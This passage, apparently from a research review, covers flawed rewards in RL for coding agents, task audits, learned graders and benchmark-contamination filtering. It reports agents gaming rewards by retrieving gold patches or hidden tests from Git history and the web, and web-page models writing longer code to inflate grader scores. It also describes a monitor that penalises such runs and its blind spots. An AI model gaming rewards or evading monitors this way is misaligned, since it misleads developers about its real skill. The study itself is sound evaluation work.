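All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but one test also checked the warning's wording. Two attempts used the developers' wording and passed, while four others failed only that test. Training therefore made the model more likely to write the developers' sentence and less likely to write other fixes that did what the issue asked. Across six such groups, 15 attempts failed only that test, and 11 of them passed once the team removed the check on the wording.

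It is unclear how the successful attempts produced the right words. The fix added the sentence to the pandas code, so it may have been in the model's pretraining data. If so, the reward on this task favours memory over skill.

Another task comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue is a request to split one function's long results into pages, but a test requires the same change in a second function that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only that test. The only attempt that edited the second function was the only one to earn a reward, so the agent learned to do more than the issue required.

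However, most of the groups for the moto task had no effect on training, because all eight attempts in each group failed. Zhang and colleagues tracked this across three training runs on the 512 original tasks. The table compares how common the flawed tasks were with their share of the groups that produced a learning signal.

| Flawed tasks | Share of all tasks | Share of groups with a learning signal |
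|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Many developers drop tasks that the model never solves. This would remove 40% of the flawed tasks in the sample, but those tasks account for only 4% of the learning signal that comes from flawed tasks. Dropping them saves computing time but leaves nearly all of the misleading rewards in place. DAPO's dynamic sampling has the same weakness because it checks only whether the rewards in a group differ, not why.

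To see how often the flawed assertions decided the outcome, the team removed them from 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and reran the tests on attempts that had received no reward. Thirty percent of those attempts now passed. Of the 49 groups with a learning signal, 26 included at least one attempt that changed from fail to pass.

### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether cleaner tasks produce a better agent. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. Each run took 80 steps, with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks per step. The audited tasks came from SWE-Gym-Verified, which contains the 1,087 tasks that passed the audit, and they matched the original tasks in difficulty. Another set of original tasks excluded those the model never solved.

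The table shows the average score and standard deviation over the three runs. The team used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so the scores come from 397 other tasks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 |
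| Audited | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% ± 1.0 | 57.3% ± 3.7 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original ones. On each benchmark, the best run trained on original tasks beat the worst run trained on audited tasks, so neither result is conclusive by itself. The average over both benchmarks is more convincing because the ranges don't overlap. The audited runs gained between 2.8 and 5.1 points over the untrained model, and the original runs gained between 0.4 and 2.3. The gap on each benchmark is still at least 1.4 points if any single run is left out.

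Removing the never-solved tasks showed no such benefit. It gave the highest reward during training, because the remaining tasks were easier, but the average gain on the benchmarks was 0.9 points, compared with 1.4 for the original tasks and 3.9 for the audited ones. Without one bad run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, still below that of the audited set.

The difference appeared late in training. On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, the original runs peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by the end, while the audited runs ended at 53.0%. A short training run might therefore not reveal the problem.

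The original set was also better than a random sample of SWE-Gym, because the team had already removed duplicates and vague issues and limited never-solved tasks to 15%, compared with 54% in the source pool. Auditing a less carefully prepared dataset might help more. But the experiment covers one small model, one scaffold and one source of tasks. It also can't separate the benefit of removing misleading rewards from that of replacing impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones.

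The audit cost at least $1.30 per task, or roughly $3,000 in total. A cheaper version that uses only a model's first rating, without any witness, might be enough. Claude's first rating matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks, and GPT's matched it on 95%. Nobody has yet trained an agent on tasks that passed only this cheaper check.

### Results from other training sets

Two other groups report gains from filtering. Liu and colleagues combined tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and another mined dataset, Scale-SWE. Of 21,099 candidates, 17,861 passed the usual check with the gold patch. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then looked for inconsistencies between the issue, the tests and the gold patch. To check whether the tests were too lenient, it wrote plausible wrong patches and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned the full reward. The team kept 7,500 tasks after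 rewriting the issue in 1,233 of them.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B on these tasks and, separately, on 7,500 tasks that had passed the usual check but failed the agent's. Training on the filtered tasks gave higher scores on SWE-bench Verified at all five points compared during training. Because the comparison set contained only rejected tasks, a developer who filtered an ordinary mixture of good and bad tasks would probably gain less.

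The team's longest runs suggest a smaller benefit from filtering. Training on unfiltered R2E-Gym tasks raised the 4B model's score from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.0% to 38.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. The model trained on the filtered mixture scored 65.0% on Verified and the same 38.3% on Pro. The Pro result is more reliable because Liu and colleagues used Verified to choose their checkpoints, but the two runs also differed in ways other than filtering.

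The other report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses an agent that explores the repository and runs commands to judge whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Measured against human labels, the judge's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 91% for clarity and 81% for whether the tests match. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were again more often low quality. In RL on an internal Qwen model, filtering tasks with this judge improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

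Filtering is fairly likely to help, since all three studies found effects in the same direction. The size of the effect is less certain because most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons are based on single runs.

### Repairing the problem statement

Discarding every flawed task would waste a lot of data. If a test requires something the issue doesn't mention, the task can be fixed by adding the missing detail to the issue. In another moto task, removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error, according to the issue, but the hidden test also requires a specific error message. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence with that message, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from zero.

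The average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on 154 repaired tasks and didn't change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the team measured again. This supports the audit's verdicts, since the missing detail was what stopped the model.

Some repairs also make the task easier in ways that an ordinary user's request wouldn't. For one DVC task, the added requirement had to name the function that the test calls, which also shows the agent where to make the fix. The team rejected repairs that gave away the solution, and only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. This method couldn't repair another 471 tasks. Both models classified 310 of these as tasks that no change to the problem statement would help. Nearly all the others had tests that needed a private name or an internal module, or that checked calls to a mock, a stand-in for real code.

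Only 42 of the 512 audited training tasks had their statements repaired, so the gains in the experiment come mainly from removing flawed tasks. Nobody knows yet whether repairing a task is better for training than replacing it.

### Adding tests

False positives call for stricter tests, because a better problem statement doesn't prevent them. Zhang and colleagues turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into new tests. They kept a test only if the gold patch passed it, along with every other patch they hadn't classed as a false positive. This produced 493 tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training.

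The agent hardly seemed to learn from the new tests. Its reward on the 143 tasks was about 13 points lower than without them, but the drop was roughly the same when the team applied the tests to patches from agents that had never trained on them. After training with the tests, the agent passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often in the two runs the team compared. Scores on the two benchmarks didn't clearly change either, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they might not show an improvement.

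Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They tried to strengthen the tests for tasks where a wrong patch had passed, and succeeded for 92% of them. They then trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones, on the same 4,889 tasks. The model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other model's best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. The model trained with the new tests also had fewer tasks on which all eight attempts passed (29.0% against 40.9% by step 250), presumably because some of the other model's passing patches were wrong.

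The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues chose tasks because their tests were weak and strengthened the tests of every one, whereas Zhang and colleagues added tests to about a quarter of their tasks. Zhang's tests also catch patches that break existing behaviour, while Liu's target patches that don't fix the reported problem, which are arguably worse to reward. But Liu and colleagues ran each version only once.

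The type of error may matter more than the number of errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced consistent grading errors into RL on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, training slowed down, stopped improving or collapsed, and the overall error rate didn't predict which would happen. The paper leaves coding tasks for future work.

A model can also learn to write stricter tests. The test-writing agent in *EXECCRITIC* earns some reward when its test passes the usual check with the gold patch, and more if the test also separates good candidate patches from bad ones. The extra reward addresses the weakness of that check, but it requires patches already labelled as good or bad.

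### Passing the tests by finding the answer

A correct patch deserves no reward if the agent copied it, for instance from later commits in the project's Git history. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in 60 runs on SWE-Bench Pro. With the full history and an internet connection, a Qwen3.8-27B agent found the answer or the hidden tests in 19 runs and solved 65% of the tasks, compared with 50% when both were blocked.

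*The Verification Horizon* found that the problem can return during RL even after such measures. In a hardened environment, 4.3% of a Qwen model's training runs retrieved part of the solution. These runs passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training encourages retrieval. The Qwen team added a monitor that checks each run's commands, network requests and file edits and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. An agent regularly reviews new runs for tricks that the monitor doesn't yet detect.

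The table shows the average over SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro after training with and without the monitor.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Solved with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so the test results alone would have suggested that the monitor made the model worse. The improvement in honest solutions is probably smaller than it looks, because the first row counts every suspicious run as a failure, even when the agent could have solved the task properly. The same monitor also defines what counts as suspicious, so a trick it misses would count as an honest solution.

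### Grading without tests

Some developers use a model to judge the agent's work, either alongside the tests or instead of them. A learned grader can give partial credit and doesn't need a container to run tests. But it makes mistakes of its own, and it is often trained using the same faulty tests.

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a grader with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It reads a whole trajectory and predicts whether the agent solved the task, answering YES or NO. Its score is

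r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

so if the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, r is 0.75.

When the grader SWE-RM picked the best of 32 attempts, Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. But a grader that picks well may still be unsuitable for RL, because picking depends only on which attempt the grader scores highest, while RL uses the score of every attempt. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best attempt (gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points), yet training improved steadily with one and collapsed with the other.

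Shum and colleagues found two measurements that did distinguish the graders. The first, AUC, is the chance that a random successful run gets a higher score than a random failed one. It was 0.76 for the good grader and 0.67 for the bad one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between the grader's scores and the actual success rate. If runs with a score of 0.9 succeed 60% of the time, the gap is 0.3. The average gap was 0.08 for the good grader and 0.21 for the bad one.

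For RL, the team added SWE-RM's score, r, to the test result. A run that passes the tests earns 1 + r, one that fails earns r, and an unfinished one earns r − 0.5. With this reward, a Qwen3-30B-A3B agent scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% with tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved quickly at first but did less well later. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the combined reward gave 35.7%, tests alone 33.3%, SWE-RM alone 33.0% and the poorly calibrated grader 21.0%.

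The combination reduces the effect of the tests' errors but can't reverse them, because a failing run never earns more than a passing one. SWE-RM also learned to judge success from test results, partly on SWE-Gym. Occasional errors may average out over many tasks, but if tests consistently accept a certain kind of bad patch, SWE-RM will probably learn to accept it too.

Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after SFT and 78% after RL. However, 66% of the runs in the test set were successful, so always answering YES would have matched the SFT version. On runs from R2E-Gym, the final grader was 62% accurate, while always answering YES would have scored 68%. Overall, it correctly labelled only 64% of failed runs, so it would often accept bad patches if used as a reward. Hu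 and Chong haven't yet tried using it that way in RL, and its labels also come from unit tests.

Other graders work from a rubric, or checklist. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader in which an agent explores the repository and writes a list of requirements for each task, weighted from 1 to 3. Another model judges which requirements a patch meets. If a patch meets requirements with weights 3 and 1 but misses one with weight 2, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. This grader doesn't use the hidden tests, so errors in those tests don't affect the score.

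The checklist grader's scores agree fairly well with the tests, with an AUC of 0.89. When it chose among 16 patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, 54.2% of its choices passed, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 50.2% for a model that judged the patches without a checklist. At least one of the 16 was correct on 65.6% of tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues also examined patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the checklist. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed requirements to be useful, for example because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It judged the other 46% not useful, often because the checklist required one particular fix. Such a grader can therefore catch some incorrect patches that pass the tests, but it also gives low scores to some correct ones.

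In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a rubric to improve SFT data. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and a grader that can see the gold patch picks one according to criteria such as how much information it would yield. The method still relies on the tests to identify correct patches, because a run enters the training set only if its final patch passes them. Training on 500 ordinary successful runs raised a 36-billion-parameter model from 28.0% to 36.6% on SWE-bench Verified, while runs guided by the rubric raised it to between 39.3% and 42.6%. With a stronger starting model, the corresponding scores were 46.8% and 50.6%.

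The same is true of a method in which the agent grades itself. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the model compares its own failed attempts at a task, with the gold patch for reference, and the better ones get a small bonus of up to 0.15. This raised Qwen3-14B's score from 32.1% to 34.7%. The bonus lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt failed. However, 69% of such groups in Zhang and colleagues' runs on original SWE-Gym tasks came from flawed tasks. The bonus could help there by favouring good fixes that the tests reject, but it could also teach the agent to imitate arbitrary details of the gold patch.

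Graders can also replace the tests. *Dockerless* (2026) uses an agent that inspects the repository to judge patches, both for selecting SFT data and as the reward in RL. Liu and colleagues list its 9-billion-parameter model at 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, against 56.2% for the original Qwen model, though the two were tested in different scaffolds. *SWE-World* (2026) uses one model to imitate the results of running code and another to assign the reward. These methods allow training on projects that nobody has managed to install.

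A grader may be less reliable in new conditions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found that graders trained to score unfinished runs can be sensitive to a change of agent or scaffold. In *SWE-Shepherd* (2026), using a grader to help an agent choose its next action lowered the agent's score on 100 tasks from 57% to 51%, although the agent took fewer steps.

RL creates such changes by itself, since the agent keeps changing and is rewarded for whatever the grader scores highly. The Qwen team saw this when it trained models to build web pages, using graders that scored each page from its code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without making the pages better. A grader that clicked through each page in a browser gave better results, and the code stayed about the same length.

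## Removing benchmark overlap from training data

An agent can pass a benchmark task by recalling a fix it saw in training, even when the tests are accurate and it can't look up the answer. Developers try to prevent this by removing benchmark material from the training data, a process called decontamination. How well this works depends on how the material got into the data.

### How benchmark material enters training

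Most benchmark overlap enters during pretraining. Pretraining data can include the fixed code and descriptions of the fixes in release notes, code reviews and forum discussions. Many developers also deliberately collect issues and pull requests. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists both among the training data of an open code model. *GLM-5* (2026) describes an open model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University whose developers joined issues, pull requests, code changes and related source files into single training texts, using about 10 million issue–pull request pairs. If a benchmark's pull request is among them, the model trains on the problem statement and the gold patch together. Alibaba's Qwen team describes a similar method in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). It undoes each pull request to recover the old code, then trains the model to write the edit from the issue text.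 SWE-bench makes its tasks in almost the same way.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, forums and derived datasets, so blocking the original isn't enough. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the RL data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. The developers had also reported Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic, which rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during RL. They have since corrected the error, but a similar mistake in a private dataset would probably go unnoticed.

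Training tasks can come from the benchmark's own repositories, and datasets built from other datasets can inherit this overlap. The Qwen team produced about 800,000 tasks by inserting new bugs into SWE-smith, SWE-rebench and other public datasets. If a project's snapshot is newer than a benchmark fix, the agent can read the fixed code while it works on an unrelated bug. A teacher model that has memorized a fix can also reproduce it in the trajectories used to train its student.

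A benchmark can leak into a model even if the model never trains on it. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the best benchmark score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the ten will score on average about 1.5 points above the true level. A fresh set of tasks would show none of that gain. The same thing happens when developers use the benchmark to choose a dataset, a prompt or a learning rate.

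The Qwen team plots scores on SWE-bench Verified against the number of RL steps, the amount of training data and the variety of tool formats. If these curves guided its choices, the final score on Verified is probably somewhat too high. Pan and colleagues found that models consistently score lower on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench. They suggest that models and scaffolds may be overfitted to SWE-bench, though SWE-Gym also includes some especially complicated projects. Filtering the training data cannot prevent this kind of overfitting, so developers have to make their choices on one set of tasks and report scores on another, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested their audited tasks.

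### Filters that compare where tasks come from

For training tasks built from pull requests, the simplest filter compares identifiers. Each SWE-bench task has a name that combines the project with the pull request's number, so a developer can delete any training task with the same combination. This removes very little data, at most 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified. But the filter misses duplicate fixes, because projects often copy a fix to an older release through a second pull request with its own number. It also can't check tasks made by inserting bugs, or many tasks built from commits, because they have no pull request.

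Comparing the changes themselves catches some of these. Git gives each commit a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents and history. A fork keeps the hashes of the commits it inherits, so this method works even if the fork has a different name. The hash changes, however, when someone applies the same fix to another branch. Comparing the lines of the patches is more robust. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open code model from Meta, measures the overlap between two patches with the Jaccard similarity:

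J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A and B are the sets of lines in the two patches. The Astropy fix that made the QDP reader ignore case removed two lines and added two, so its patch has four changed lines. Suppose a training patch contains the same four lines and 36 others. Then J is 4/40, or 0.1, although the training patch includes the whole fix. CWM's developers checked that every J was below 0.2, so this patch would have passed. Dividing the number of shared lines by the size of the gold patch instead would give 4/4, or 1. Neither version catches a fix that does the same thing with different code. Each removes little training data, since few unrelated patches share many lines.

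CWM's developers used this only as a second check, after removing every environment built from a repository in SWE-bench Verified. Excluding whole repositories also deals with copied fixes, inserted bugs and later changes to the same function, but it discards far more data. When Jain and colleagues removed SWE-bench's projects from R2E-Gym, they lost 44% of their tasks. The loss also grows with each new benchmark, because benchmarks and training sets both draw on popular projects with good tests.

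The exclusion also has to cover forks and renamed copies. GitHub tracks forks made with its own button and redirects old project names to new ones, but it doesn't link a copy uploaded as a new project to the original. Some copies are inside other software, such as Python's package installer, pip, which contains the requests library, one of SWE-bench's 12 projects. Exclusion lists also go out of date. SWE-Gym came out before SWE-Bench Pro, so its developers couldn't have checked for overlap with that benchmark.

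A date cutoff is stricter still. It keeps only material, from any project, that predates the benchmark's fixes. For SWE-bench, whose tasks span years of each project's history, this would mean discarding much of modern code. Developers of general models don't do this. The pretraining data for Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, runs to 30 September 2025, about two years after SWE-bench came out. The more practical approach is to leave the training data alone and test on newer tasks, which is why *SWE-rebench* (2025) keeps collecting them. Dates can also mislead because a fix may be public in a discussion or on a development branch for months before the maintainers merge it.

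### Filters that compare text

Most pretraining text has no pull-request number, so developers look for matching passages. The usual unit is the n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive tokens or words. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes training for software engineering agents, uses sequences of 13 tokens and computes a leakage ratio:

leakage ratio = |G_e ∩ G_x| / |G_e|

Here G_e is the set of 13-token sequences in the benchmark item and G_x is the set in the training text.

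A patch of 20 tokens contains eight 13-token sequences, starting at tokens 1 to 8. If a training file contains the same patch, all eight match and the ratio is 100%. If the file uses a different name for the variable at token 10, the ratio falls to zero, although the fix is the same. This is because every sequence, from the first (tokens 1 to 13) to the last (tokens 8 to 20), includes token 10. Changing token 1 instead would break only the first sequence and leave a ratio of 7/8, or 88%. A fix with fewer than 13 tokens has no 13-token sequences to match.

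In practice, the compared text is often longer. *daVinci-Dev* applies the ratio to HumanEval (OpenAI's 164 handwritten problems) and an extended version, comparing the problem text as well as the solution. It handles SWE-bench Verified separately.

Developers can make the match looser. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes removing any training text that shares ten consecutive words with a benchmark. StarCoder 2's developers ignored spaces and line breaks so reformatted code would still match. But they didn't filter documentation, where many projects publish their release notes.

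Looser matching removes more uncontaminated text, though the total loss can be tiny. *CIDR* (2026), which describes a dataset of industrial source code, reports removing every file that shared even one 13-token sequence with a benchmark solution. The filter removed 907 of 404,720 files, or 0.22%. Of these, 380 matched the PHP translation of one short exercise on splitting a list. Most of the removed files seem to have contained common programming idioms, not copied answers.

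These filters work better for short exercises than for repository tasks. A filter that searches for any line of a SWE-bench project will remove nearly every version of that project, while one that searches only for the gold patch may have just a few lines to match.

Embedding similarity can detect benchmark items that have been reworded. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Developers can then remove training text that is close enough to a benchmark item. Choosing the threshold is difficult. Spiesberger and colleagues examined the closest 0.1% of matches to two programming benchmarks. Almost none of the matches with a similarity below 0.35 were true duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8. A high threshold therefore misses many duplicates and a low one throws away useful data. The choice may be even harder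 for repository tasks, since any two tasks from the same project have a lot in common. Computing the embeddings also takes a lot of compute. The team needed two days on eight H100 GPUs for 260 GB of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

Benchmark makers can put a long random string, called a canary string, in each file they publish, and model developers can then discard any document that contains it. This removes almost no useful data, but it works only if developers search for the string and people who copy the benchmark leave it in. It also doesn't catch code in the original repositories. Astropy's code, for example, contains the fix for the QDP reader but no canary, because the benchmark's makers don't control that repository.

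### Duplicates with different wording

Spiesberger and colleagues examined how much benchmark material remains in training data after ordinary filtering. They looked for what they call semantic duplicates, which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. Training on semantic duplicates is called soft contamination.

One study searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for duplicates of problems in two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short Python exercises) and a set of competition problems from the website Codeforces. For each test problem, it used embedding similarity to select 100 close matches from each dataset. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each match was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged.

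Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. The team considers these figures lower bounds because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. But the judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a human-labelled sample as duplicates. With 100 or more candidates per problem, errors at that rate would often produce at least one false duplicate, and it is unclear how many the second check removed. These errors hardly affect the MBPP figure, because 40% of the close matches counted as duplicates. The Codeforces figure is less certain, and a safer one may be 28.4%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

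The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any part of a string. Its "duplicate" asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same textbook algorithm solves both, and a programmer who had learned it from the second problem wouldn't be cheating by using it on the first. Of the Codeforces duplicates, 63.2% were different problems with the same algorithm, and another 15.3% were close to word-for-word copies.

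The team then tested how many of the duplicates standard filters would have removed.

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character matches, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-gram matches, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

Olmo's developers had already filtered this data, which may have removed some of the easiest matches before the test. Even so, text matching can't find most of the overlap that remained.

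### What training on duplicates does to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect using MBPP, ZebraLogic, and murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR. They split each set of problems in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" problems), and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. The ranges in the table cover different ways of rewriting the problems.

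| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Rewritten duplicates: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 86–88% / 86–88% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 28–39% / 28–37% |

Training on rewritten duplicates of benchmark problems raised scores a great deal on MuSR, moderately on MBPP and hardly at all on ZebraLogic, where the most heavily altered puzzles lowered them. Scores on MuSR and MBPP rose almost as much on problems whose duplicates the model had never seen, so the model wasn't just memorising answers.

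The team calls such a gain shallow if it doesn't carry over to related benchmarks. The gain on MuSR seems shallow, because the score on another set of detective stories stayed at about 28%. But random guessing would score about 24% on those stories, so they may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. The gain from the MBPP duplicates did carry over, raising the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than contamination.

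A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied the same rate to MuSR. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained three models for ten passes over the data. The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than models trained on clean data on seen mysteries, and 10 to 11 points higher on unseen ones. For Olmo 3, the gap on unseen mysteries appeared only in the second half of training, partly because the clean model got worse.

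This probably overstates the effect in practice. Each mystery had a realistic number of duplicates, but together they made up 5% of the training set, while the clean set contained no puzzles of this type. The models may have improved because they practised solving murder mysteries, and new mysteries unrelated to the benchmark might have worked just as well. The team trained on the ordinary examples most similar to MuSR and saw no real gain, but those examples weren't murder mysteries.

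The study doesn't include any repository benchmarks. A duplicate of a repository task could be the same bug in a related library, or a fix rewritten for a fork. Knowing that fix would probably help less than knowing the answer to a short exercise, because the agent still has to find the right place in a particular codebase. The benefit of practice is more likely to apply to repository benchmarks, because thousands of training tasks now have the same form as SWE-bench tasks. Training on them may raise SWE-bench scores more than it helps with other programming work. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting results on a related benchmark alongside the main one, to show whether a gain extends beyond it.

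### What developers disclose

The table shows what developers have published about keeping benchmark tasks out of their repository data.

| Source | Disclosed filtering |
|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues (SWE-Gym) | The 11 projects are separate from those in SWE-bench |
| Liang and colleagues (SWE-Next) | No projects in common with SWE-bench |
| Badertdinov and colleagues (SWE-rebench V2) | The published filtering stages include no benchmark check |
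| *CWM* | No projects from SWE-bench Verified, plus a check for similar patches |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Removal of samples related to SWE-bench Verified |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Removal of pull requests that overlap with benchmarks, with no method or count in its account of the data |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) | No benchmark filter in the sections on coding data |
| *GLM-5* | No benchmark filter in the sections on coding data |

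The smaller research datasets have the clearest exclusion rules, perhaps because leaving out SWE-bench's 12 repositories is easy when the data comes from a short list of projects. Excluding them mattered more for SWE-Next than for most datasets, since Liang and colleagues started with the top 100 Python packages in each category, where SWE-bench's projects are likely to appear.

The disclosures for the larger models are much harder to assess. The Qwen team mentions removing overlap from the pull requests it used for pretraining and agent tasks, but this could mean anything from removing matching identifiers to excluding whole projects. The team doesn't mention this step when describing its 800,000 tasks with inserted bugs. It also kept its fine-tuning and RL tasks separate from each other, which is useful but doesn't affect overlap with benchmarks.

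KAT-Coder-V2.5 is a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Its developers built over 100,000 environments, mostly from real pull requests and commits, and deleted the Git history. Deleting the history prevents cheating during a run, but it doesn't remove benchmark tasks from the training set. The developers also had a model write new problem statements based on the gold patch and the tests. If a benchmark task got into the data, its statement would no longer match the benchmark's text, so only a comparison of patches or project names would find it. The Qwen team has a model rewrite web pages, which creates the same difficulty for any text filter that runs afterwards.

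KAT-Coder-V2.5 scores 65.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%) among the five models compared. It also comes second on a private benchmark drawn from Kuaishou's development work, which is some evidence that overlap with Pro doesn't explain its rank. But Kuaishou also describes the private benchmark as a basis for selecting training data. Selecting data that way could favour the company's own model, much as choosing checkpoints by benchmark score does.

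If a company doesn't describe how it filtered its training data, nobody outside the company can check the filtering. The missing description doesn't prove that a model is contaminated, because the team may have filtered carefully without publishing the details. Published methods for general models are also limited. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine releases from seven developers and found that every named method compared text. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it gave no details.

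### What the base model already knows

Filtering the training tasks can't remove what the model learned in earlier training. SWE-Gym and SWE-Next both fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder, whose developers filtered their data against "key datasets". They named HumanEval, MBPP and two sets of mathematics problems, but not SWE-bench. All of SWE-bench's fixes were public before Qwen2.5-Coder came out in 2024, and the model was trained on a great deal of public code, so it has probably seen many of them.

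Leaving a benchmark task out of supervised fine-tuning and RL keeps the model from learning more about it during those stages, but neither stage has a step that would erase what the model already knows.

Fine-tuning may even help a model use benchmark fixes it already knew. In the SWE-Gym experiments, the models often got stuck in loops before fine-tuning, and a model that never edits the file can't make much use of a fix it remembers. Most of the gain from fine-tuning may be real skill, but some could come from submitting remembered fixes, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Comparisons between datasets are more reliable when the fine-tuned models share a base model, since they all start with the same knowledge.

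Removing the fixes from the base model would mean filtering the pretraining data and retraining from scratch, which for GLM-5 would involve 28.5 trillion tokens. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that filters become less reliable at this scale. Excluding the benchmark's projects entirely would be more thorough, but the model would know less about Django and other libraries that programmers use every day. When a benchmark comes out after a model has finished training, the model's developers can't have filtered for it. They can only test the finished model for signs of memorization, or use tasks whose fixes didn't exist when the training data was collected.

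## Testing whether a finished model remembers benchmark tasks

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to test the finished model for signs that it has memorized benchmark tasks. They can prompt it about a task, check whether its output includes details that the problem statement doesn't reveal, or compare its patches with the gold patches. These tests can show that a model was probably trained on a task, but it is much harder to show that it solved the task because of that training.

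### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

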